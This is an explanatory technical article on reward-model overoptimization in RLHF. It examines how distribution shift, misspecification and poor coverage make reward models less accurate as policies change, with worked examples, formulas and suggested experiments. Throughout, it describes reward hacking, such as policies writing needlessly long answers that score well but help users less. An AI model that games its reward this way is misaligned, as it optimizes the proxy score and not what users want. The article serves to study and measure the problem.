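# Reward model accuracy on shifted policy outputs as a cause of overoptimization

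## What is a reward model asked to judge that it was not trained on?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness or tact, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But training requires judgments on far more answers than people can read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then use its score in place of human judgment.

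A reward model's score only approximates what people want. Training a language model hard towards higher scores may raise the scores but produce answers that people like no better, or like less. Researchers call this overoptimization. One explanation is that the language model changes during training while the reward model does not, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, and it makes more mistakes on them.

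### The training pipeline

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) describes the recipe's three steps and gives their rough size in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. A freshly pretrained model merely continues whatever text it receives. Developers train it further on about 10,000 prompts with good answers, mostly written by people, until it answers questions. The result is the starting policy. ("Policy" is the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions; here it means the model that writes the responses.)
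2. Reward modelling. The starting policy writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and labellers mark the one they prefer. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this. The reward model usually begins as a copy of the starting policy, with a new output layer that produces a single number, and training adjusts it until the preferred responses tend to get the higher number.
3. Optimization. The policy writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the policy writes again, and the cycle repeats. In the basic recipe nobody labels anything during this step.

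The policy's responses start to diverge from the labelled ones at the first update of the optimization step. Until then, the policy is still the starting policy, so its responses come from the same distribution as those the labellers compared. Each update then changes the policy while the reward model stays fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that as the policy's responses drift away from those in the reward model's training data, the reward model becomes inaccurate, even as its score keeps rising. The prompts may also differ between reward model training and optimization, but that mismatch exists from the start and stays about the same size if the set of prompts is fixed, whereas the mismatch in responses can widen with every update.

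A preference label records which reply a user preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking recent sources. The user preferred the second reply, which was more up to date but also longer, more cautious and more courteous. A reward model could fit the label by rewarding any of these qualities. Rewarding length does little harm while long answers also tend to be correct, but it becomes harmful once optimization has made answers longer than any in the labelled data. *From Approximation to Emergence*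 (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes policies that write needlessly long answers, which score well but help the user less. It calls the underlying problem a "reward-model generalization gap", the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the distribution behind its comparison data and how well it does so on the optimized policy's responses.

### How the score enters training

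Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The probability that a labeller prefers $y_c$ is then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over the labelled dataset $D$:

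$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

A pair adds about 0.13 to the summed loss if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below.

The loss is averaged only over $D$. A style of response that never occurs in $D$ contributes nothing to the loss, so its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The loss also depends only on differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the score has no natural zero, and anyone comparing two reward models has to put them on a common scale first.

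In the optimization step the policy $\pi$ does not chase the score alone. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy puts more probability on responses that the starting policy rarely produced. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe the penalty as a way of keeping the policy near the reward model's training distribution, so the standard method already includes some protection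 against distribution shift.

It is a blunt one. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use as an idealised version of reinforcement learning:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Errors in the score therefore go into the exponent. Suppose the reward model scores one response a point too high. With $\beta = 0.5$, that response becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the right score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. The KL divergence also measures only how far the policy has moved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting its score or its true quality, while a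 small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not make the policy any better at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

A simpler procedure leaves the policy's parameters alone. In best-of-n, a fixed policy writes $n$ responses to the prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score:

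$$y^* = \arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,n\}} r(x,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

Best-of-n sampling does no optimization at $n=1$ and applies more optimization pressure as $n$ grows. Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the selected responses and ordinary ones as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 nats for $n=2$, about 6 for $n=1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n=60{,}000$. These figures do not translate directly to reinforcement learning, which needed far more divergence in the same experiments to achieve a similar effect. Best-of-n is also useful for studying distribution shift, because every candidate comes from the starting policy, so the reward model scores the kind of response it learned from, however large $n$ becomes.

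### Accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as some trusted standard. For $N$ test pairs, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define it as

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big],$$

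where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random guessing gets 50%. Reward models beat that by less than a newcomer might expect, even on familiar ground. The public model that LeVine and colleagues tested reached 72.3% on English summaries similar to its training data.

Some of the shortfall can come from the labels. Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model to label 300,000 pairs, drawing each label at random with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gave for the model's scores. Of these labels, 33.6% contradicted the ranking by score, so a perfect copy of the model would reach only about 66% accuracy on them. This ceiling is lower when the two responses in a pair are closer in quality, so an accuracy figure means little without some idea of how hard the pairs were. Developers usually report accuracy on held-out pairs from the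 original labelled set, but Liu and colleagues stress that good results there do not guarantee good results on the responses that optimization later finds.

Calibration concerns the size of the score difference as well as its direction. A reward model's confidence in a ranking is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it scores higher, and so is never below 0.5. The model is well calibrated if its rankings are right as often as its confidence implies; of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. The analyst sorts the $n$ test pairs into $M$ bins by confidence (LeVine and colleagues use ten) and averages the distance between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the pairs:

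$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a reward model judges 100 pairs, each with confidence 0.8, and gets 65 right, its accuracy is 65%. All the pairs fall into one bin, so the ECE is $|0.65 - 0.80| = 0.15$. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a score lead of 1.39 points, but an accuracy of 65% warrants a lead of only 0.62. The reward model ranks most of the pairs correctly, but its score margins are more than twice as large as its accuracy warrants.

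Adding 100 pairs with confidence 0.6, of which the reward model gets 60 right, lowers accuracy to 62.5% but also halves the ECE to 0.075. Accuracy can therefore get worse while calibration improves, and a study that reports only one of them can miss the change in the other.

Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the optimization method. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the calibration but not the rankings, so best-of-n returns the same responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces a different policy, because inflated margins between scores outweigh the penalty. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for software-engineering agents, examines a related case in which the score is meant to be the probability that an agent's attempt succeeded. Systematic over- or underconfidence in that score directly distorts the policy's updates.

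### What overoptimization looks like

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, developed the usual method for observing overoptimization. Collecting enough human labels to track true quality throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with both models. At first both scores rose, but with further optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. This pattern is overoptimization, and the proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the gain in proxy reward exceeds the gain in gold reward once both are on a common scale. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization,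 which comes from relying too heavily on an outside signal, from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data but does poorly on new data.

Researchers still use the setup with larger models; Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The gold model is convenient because it can label any response at any point in training at almost no cost. But it is not a person, and Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out every error that arises because labels fail to capture what people want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another in ways that people and reward models do not.

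### Three claims to test

The explanation by distribution shift is easy to state and easy to believe, and it bundles together claims that could come apart:

1. Pairwise accuracy falls, and calibration worsens, on responses from later versions of the policy.
2. This decline accounts for the proxy–gold gap.
3. Restoring the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses removes the gap.

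To check for a decline in accuracy, the experimenter freezes the reward model, saves copies of the policy during training, draws pairs of responses from each copy, and compares the reward model's rankings with gold labels. The main confounder is the difficulty of the pairs. If training makes a policy's responses more alike, accuracy can fall even though the reward model ranks any given pair as well as before.

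It is hard to link a decline in reward model accuracy to the gap between proxy and true reward, because so many quantities drift steadily during a training run that almost any two curves will look related. The evidence would be better if the gap opened when accuracy started to fall, grew larger in runs where accuracy fell further, and stayed small where accuracy held up.

Restoring the reward model's accuracy is an intervention and deserves the most weight as evidence, but it needs a control. The obvious method, collecting new labels on the current policy's responses, also gives the reward model more data. Gao and colleagues found that more labelled data by itself improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization. A fair comparison therefore collects the same number of extra labels on responses from the starting policy. If those labels help just as much, the benefit came from the amount of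 data and had little to do with the shift.

A gap between proxy and gold reward can also open when the reward model has lost no accuracy, because selecting on any imperfect score favours the responses it overrates. Gao and colleagues thought that both processes occurred in their runs. They attributed the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to failures outside the reward model's training distribution, though they expected this rather than measured it. The two explanations differ on the third claim. If selection alone can produce a gap, part of the gap should remain even after the reward model's accuracy on the current policy is restored to its starting level.

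## Why would a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

A reward model that had learned exactly what labellers value would stay accurate as the policy's outputs changed. There are two reasons a reward model may not learn this. The first is misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters matches people's preferences everywhere, so training finds one that matches them well on the responses in the dataset. The second is a lack of labels, where a good setting exists but the dataset contains too little information about the new kinds of response to identify it. Collecting more labels on the starting policy's responses helps with a lack of labels but not with misspecification.

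Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Here an input is a prompt with two responses, so using the term assumes that labellers would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it.

### Parameters fitted to the wrong outputs

Ackermann and colleagues base their explanation of overoptimization on misspecification. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of responses from policy $\pi$. The argument has three steps.

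1. The labels cover responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$. As their number grows, training approaches the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_0}$.
2. After $t$ updates the policy is $\pi_t$, and the reward model has to rank the responses of $\pi_t$. The best parameters for that job, $\theta^*$, minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}$.
3. It follows from the definition of a minimum that

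$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\theta^*).$$

The two sides are equal when $\pi_t=\pi_0$, which normally holds only before the first update. After that, if the reward model is misspecified, $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ generally differ, and more labels on the starting policy's responses only bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$. The estimate is then inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to $\theta^*$ however large the dataset.

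Each policy update makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely if it scores below. If the error in $\theta^\circ$ puts a response on the wrong side of the average, the update changes its probability in the wrong direction, and sampling more responses does not correct this. RLHF may therefore fail to find the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

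The inequality is weak because it holds for any two distributions and does not show how large the difference is. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere, that setting minimises both losses and the difference is zero. The inequality also compares two reward models on the same responses, whereas the claim that accuracy falls compares one reward model on earlier and later responses. If the current policy's pairs happen to be easy to rank, the old reward model can have a lower loss on them than on its own training distribution and still do worse than $\theta^*$.

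The paper wrongly states that the fitted model's loss must rise as the policy moves away, and that $\theta^*$ must do worse on the starting policy's pairs than on the current policy's. The definitions guarantee only that the sum of these two differences in loss is not negative, so whether accuracy falls has to be measured.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows how bad the compromise can be. Suppose one number $x$ describes each response, say how formal its tone is, and true quality is $q(x) = 2x - x^2$. Quality rises until $x=1$ and falls after that. The reward model can only represent straight lines, $r(x)=wx$. For two responses with $x_1 > x_2$,

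$$q(x_1)-q(x_2) = (x_1-x_2)(2-x_1-x_2),$$

so the more formal response is better only if $x_1+x_2$ is less than 2. A reward model with a positive slope prefers it every time.

If the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the more formal response is always the better one. Training on Bradley–Terry labels gives the reward model a slope close to 1, so it ranks every pair correctly. Optimization then pushes the policy towards higher $x$. With the slope frozen at 1, the figures change as follows.

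| Policy's responses | Pairs ranked correctly | Slope that would fit best | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ from 0 to 1 | 100% | about 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| $x$ from 1 to 2 | 0% | about −1 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

The score climbs steadily, while quality rises and then drops back to where it began. Accuracy starts to fall well before quality does. It is down to 87.5% when the responses lie between 0.25 and 1.25, and mean quality peaks when accuracy reaches 50%. So a policy can keep improving for some time while the reward model it is optimized against loses accuracy.

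Another million labels between 0 and 1 would not change the slope. On responses between 1 and 2, that slope has an expected loss of about 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a slope of −1 and 0.69 for a coin toss. The losses of 0.75 and 0.67 are the two sides of the inequality, and the difference between them is large enough here that the reward model does worse than a coin toss.

A quadratic reward model, $r(x)=w_1x+w_2x^2$, would not have this problem. It matches true quality exactly when $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$, and enough labels between 0 and 1 will determine these weights even though quality never falls in that range. The labels reveal the curvature because labellers prefer $x=0.2$ to $x=0$ about 59% of the time, but $x=1$ to $x=0.8$ only 51% of the time. The trained model then ranks every pair between 1 and 2 correctly without any labels from that range. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation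 Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states the general rule for regression that ordinary training is enough in the limit if the model is correctly specified, and that covariate shift becomes serious when it is not.

The data can reveal the peak only if the labels are noisy in the right proportions. If labellers always chose the better response, the response with the higher $x$ would win every comparison between 0 and 1, and the data would contain no sign of a peak. Ackermann and colleagues label their language-model data this way, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner.

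### The same failure in a small network

The paper's own illustration uses points in a plane instead of text. There is one prompt, and a response is a pair of numbers $a=(a_1,a_2)$, each between −1.5 and 1.5. The true reward is a variant of the Rastrigin function, a bumpy surface that researchers use to test optimizers:

$$r(a) = \big|\,\lVert a\rVert_2 - 0.7\,\big| + \sin(4\pi a_1) + \sin(6\pi a_2).$$

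The sine terms run through six cycles in one direction and nine in the other. The reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units. Each unit adds one smooth step across the plane, and four steps cannot fit that many cycles. The starting policy is a normal distribution centred on the origin, with variance 0.7 in each direction. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy against the learned reward, and tracked the reward model's pairwise accuracy on the current policy's samples during training.

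The reward model was accurate on samples from the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly once the policy began to change. True reward first rose and then fell.

Harder pairs could explain some of that fall. But after 200,000 samples, the researchers also refitted the same four-unit network to the same old labels, giving more weight to points that the current policy favoured. The refitted network was more accurate near the current policy. Pair difficulty cannot explain this improvement, because both networks were compared on the same region. At least part of the lost accuracy therefore came from fitting the wrong points. However, the researchers built in the misspecification, so the experiment shows that this mechanism can reduce accuracy, but not how much it matters for a reward model with billions of parameters.

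### Are large reward models misspecified?

Reward models might not be misspecified. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that modern models are expressive enough to make most problems "approximately" well specified. They prove that in the well-specified case, no method beats ordinary unweighted training on the original data by more than a constant factor. This guarantee does not hold under misspecification. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, took the opposite view of a closely related problem, the use of learned predictors to design proteins and materials, where a search procedure also drifts away from the predictor's training data. They regarded the predictor as "almost certain to be misspecified".

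Making a reward model larger removes only some of its misspecification. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A. If people have such preferences, the best-fitting scores depend on which pairs the dataset contains, regardless of the network's size.

The theorem by Ge and colleagues offers little reassurance in practice, because it applies once the number of labels passes a threshold that grows with the number of parameters. Reward models commonly have billions of parameters and tens of thousands of comparisons, so a shortage of informative labels seems at least as likely a cause of the inaccuracy as a lack of capacity.

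### Too few labels where the policy goes

Even the quadratic model needs more data to be reliable further out. Ge and colleagues show that the excess loss on the new distribution shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information on the original and the new distribution. Fisher information measures how much a typical label reveals about each parameter. The trace is large when the new distribution depends heavily on parameters about which the original labels say little. For the quadratic model trained between 0 and 1, treating the label noise as constant, the trace is 2 on that same range, 17 between 0.5 and 1.5, and 62 between 1 and 2. It would take roughly 30 times as many labels to do as well between 1 and 2 as between 0 and 1. A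 small mistake about the curvature barely matters at first and matters a great deal later.

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually discuss this problem as coverage: how well the training data represent the outputs the policy can reach. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities,

$$C = \max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

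A coverage constant of $C=20$ means that no response is more than 20 times as likely under the new policy as under the starting policy. Global coverage requires such a limit for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within some KL divergence of the starting policy. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, local coverage is enough to guarantee that the policy trained by RLHF falls short of the best one, on the KL-penalised objective, by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses.

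However, $C$ can be large even when the KL divergence is limited. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a policy can make a few responses far more likely while increasing the divergence only slightly. Suppose a style of answer makes up 10% of the current policy's responses and was 22,000 times rarer at the start. The total divergence can still be below 1 nat. The starting policy would have produced that style about once in 220,000 responses. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 responses, so labellers would probably have seen the style once or not at all. The theorem's guaranteed limit on the divergence is also loose. It is $2R'/\beta$ for scores between $-R'$ and $R'$, or 200 nats if scores lie within 5 points of zero and $\beta=0.05$.

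In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) replace the largest ratio with its root mean square on the training distribution. The average error on the current policy's responses is then at most this coefficient times the root-mean-square error in training. They also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompt shift and one for response shift.

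For the rare style above, with unchanged prompts, the coefficient is about 47. A reward model that scores from 0 to 1 might score every response correctly except those in this style, which it gives 1 instead of 0. Its root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses is about 0.002, too small to detect with an ordinary held-out test. Its average error on the current policy's responses is 0.1, which is 47 times as large and the maximum the bound allows.

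The bound also separates the two causes. If the reward model is well specified, its training error goes to zero with enough labels, and so does the bound for any finite shift coefficient. A misspecified model's training error levels off above zero, and the coefficient multiplies the remaining error.

Poor coverage makes errors possible but does not cause them by itself. The quadratic model has no coverage between 1 and 2 and is still right there, because those responses share their features with the labelled ones. Song and colleagues simulated cases with and without such shared features. In the first, 16 numbers described each of 100 responses, true reward was a weighted sum of those numbers, and the 10,000 labelled pairs involved only half the responses. The best response was in the unlabelled half, but a policy trained on the learned reward still made it more likely. In the second, the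 reward of one response gave no information about the reward of any other, and labels covered only half of the 500 responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, raised the average probability of unlabelled responses although it had no information about their quality. Real reward models fall somewhere between these cases, and the probability ratios alone cannot show where.

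### Why the policy heads for the overrated responses

RLHF chooses responses by their reward model scores. Liu and colleagues stress that this makes the shift in responses adaptive, meaning that it depends on the reward model and concentrates on its errors. In most other applications of machine learning, the shift is unrelated to the model's errors. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner changes the images its diagnostic software receives, but it doesn't choose the scanner based on which images the software gets wrong.

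Split the score into true quality and error, $r=q+e$, with $e$ positive for an overrated response. Recall that the error multiplies a response's odds under the ideal KL-penalised policy by $\exp(e/\beta)$. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this factor to bias in the labels and notes that nobody has yet measured the effect in real RLHF systems. Write $s=1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization. As $s$ increases, the average error on the policy's responses changes at the rate

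$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}(r,e) = \mathrm{Var}(e)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,e).$$

If the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance on the right is zero and the average error grows at a rate equal to the variance of the errors. This happens even if the reward model initially overrates responses as often as it underrates them. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the policy's responses are overrated by an average of 0.5 points at $\beta=0.5$ and 2.5 points at $\beta=0.1$. A shift unrelated to the scores would leave the average error at zero. Selection alone would produce some of this effect without any shift.

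Responses that the reward model underrates become rarer as the policy changes, so the policy misses any improvement they offered, and the reward model's errors on them seldom appear in the policy's outputs. These errors therefore do not offset the errors on overrated responses.

The straight-line example shows the same asymmetry. If the responses had moved from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0, quality would have fallen, but the reward model would still have ranked every pair correctly. Optimization never moves the policy that way, because the scores there are lower. It moves the policy towards the peak and past it. In this example, it is obvious where the policy will go, but Fannjiang and Listgarten point out that in real design problems nobody knows which regions the search will visit, so it is hard to collect the right labels in advance.

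A reward model's accuracy can also recover as the policy changes. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that a slight change to an overrated response often changes its score a lot. If true quality varies smoothly, a large difference in score between two nearly identical responses must be a mistake. They trained a summarisation model with 1 billion parameters, periodically resetting the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, and used a gold model to measure the reward model's loss on the policy's samples. The loss fell late in each period, once the score had stopped climbing, so distance from the starting policy does not determine the error. The theory assumes continuous outputs, but text is discrete, and it does not rule out a broad region that the reward model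 consistently overrates.

A reward model can also stay calibrated as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge as the reward and checked it against an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy produced in training. The judge's probabilities continued to track the policy's true accuracy, and its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below that accuracy throughout training. The run lasted only 100 steps, and the task had definite right answers.

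## How does agreement with gold labels change during a training run?

Measuring whether a reward model loses accuracy during training requires a frozen reward model, saved copies of the policy and a gold standard that can judge new responses. Studies that plot proxy and gold reward over a run already have all three, but very few measure how often the reward model and the gold standard agree about the policy's current responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research on verifiers, the programs or models that check whether an answer is right. Almost all the error rates it collects come from fixed sets of outputs, although the outputs a verifier judges keep changing during training.

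The few measurements from inside a training run disagree with one another, partly because they measure different things.

### Measuring one checkpoint

Researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, starting before the first update. They sample at least two responses from each checkpoint for every prompt in a fixed, held-out set. After collecting gold labels for these responses, they can compute the frozen reward model's pairwise accuracy, calibration and mean overrating.

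Mean overrating is how much further the average score has risen than the average gold reward. With $q$ for the gold reward, at checkpoint $t$ it is

$$b_t=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r(x,y)-q(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)-q(x,y)\big].$$

The experimenter should put the two rewards on a common scale once, using the starting policy's responses. Rescaling both to the same average at every checkpoint would make mean overrating, $b_t$, zero throughout. On the fixed scale, mean overrating is the proxy–gold gap, so it can show that a gap has opened but not why. Accuracy and calibration are more informative about the cause, because either could stay the same while a gap opens.

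The sampling settings have to stay the same too. Temperature controls how random a language model's outputs are, so it affects how much the responses to one prompt differ. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) used a temperature of 1.0 for the responses that trained the reward model, 0.7 for the responses the policy wrote during training, and 0.01 for evaluation. Their reward model therefore scored less varied responses than those it was trained on, even before the policy's first update.

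Detecting a small decline in accuracy requires many pairs. With 1,000 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error at each checkpoint is about 2.7 percentage points.

### Which pairs to compare

Comparing two samples from the same checkpoint tests the reward model on the kind of ranking that training relies on. Each update favours responses that score above the policy's average for the prompt, which algorithms such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) estimate from a group of samples. The samples also have to come from the policy at the stage of training being measured. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports "on-policy" accuracy for several reward models, but the samples come from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the figures cannot show a later decline.

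Pairing a checkpoint's response with one from the starting policy tests whether the reward model can detect if training has helped. But a reward model that always prefers the newer response can also do well, because its accuracy equals the share of prompts on which that response is better. That share might be 80% early in training and 45% once the policy has got worse. Accuracy on these pairs therefore adds little to what the two reward curves show.

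The best and worst of several responses are easy to tell apart, so accuracy on these pairs stays high and falls slowly if the reward model gets worse. But if the pairs are chosen by the reward model's own scores, they will tend to contain its largest errors, and low accuracy may come from that selection even if the reward model has not gotten worse.

A judge's accuracy on all pairs can differ from its accuracy on the pairs used to train the policy, because some training methods discard pairs before the update. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of language-model judges. Each judge compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the training code dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out.

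### Lower accuracy without larger errors

The main confounder, as noted earlier, is that the pairs may get harder. Suppose the true quality of the policy's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the score is true quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. The correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

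For two random responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality have the same correlation $\rho$. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when these differences have the same sign, and for normal variables with mean zero the probability of that is

$$\mathrm{acc}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Let $\sigma_e$ be 0.75 throughout. If quality has a spread of 1 at the start, then $\rho=0.8$ and accuracy is 79.5%. If training makes the responses more alike and the spread shrinks to 0.5, $\rho$ drops to 0.55 and accuracy to 68.7%. That is a loss of almost 11 points, although the errors have not grown at all. Other measures react differently to the same change:

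| Measure | Quality spread 1 | Quality spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two random samples | 79.5% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy on the best and worst of eight by gold reward | about 98% | about 89% |
| Average confidence | 75.9% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy on pairs one point apart in gold reward | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Mean overrating | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter can remove the problem by sorting the pairs from every checkpoint by gold margin, the difference in gold reward between the two responses, and comparing accuracy only between pairs with similar margins. Mean overrating also avoids the problem, because it averages signed error, which does not depend on how far apart the responses are.

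Similar responses get similar scores, so the reward model becomes less confident as the pairs get harder, but its confidence falls less than its accuracy. The errors in its scores do not shrink along with the differences in quality, so a one-point lead in score becomes more likely to be a mistake. Average confidence falls by 5 points while accuracy falls by 11, and the reward model goes from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE) still improves a little, from about 0.04 to 0.02, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

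The same effect can hide a real decline in the reward model. If the spread of output quality and the spread of the reward model's error both doubled, accuracy would stay at 79.5%.

Trained policies write more uniform responses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line. A shared opening does not prove that the stories were closer in quality, but an experimenter should check the spread of gold reward before attributing a drop in accuracy to the reward model.

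### When lower accuracy starts to hurt

A reward model that is losing accuracy can still improve the policy for some time. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a measure of agreement that indicates when the harm should begin, and that researchers can estimate at every training step. For each prompt, they subtract the average over the policy's responses from both the score and the gold reward, multiply the two differences for each response, and average the products:

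$$G_t=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(r-\bar r_x)(q-\bar q_x)\big].$$

$G_t$ is the covariance of score and gold reward among the responses to a prompt. If it is positive, a small step towards higher scores should also raise gold reward. For the idealised policy $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, gold reward rises with the strength of optimization, $1/\beta$, at exactly the rate $G_t$, so it peaks when $G_t$ reaches zero. If scores and gold reward are jointly normal, zero covariance means an accuracy of 50%. In the straight-line example, gold reward also peaked just as accuracy reached 50%. Under these assumptions, a decline in accuracy from 80% to 60% would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it.

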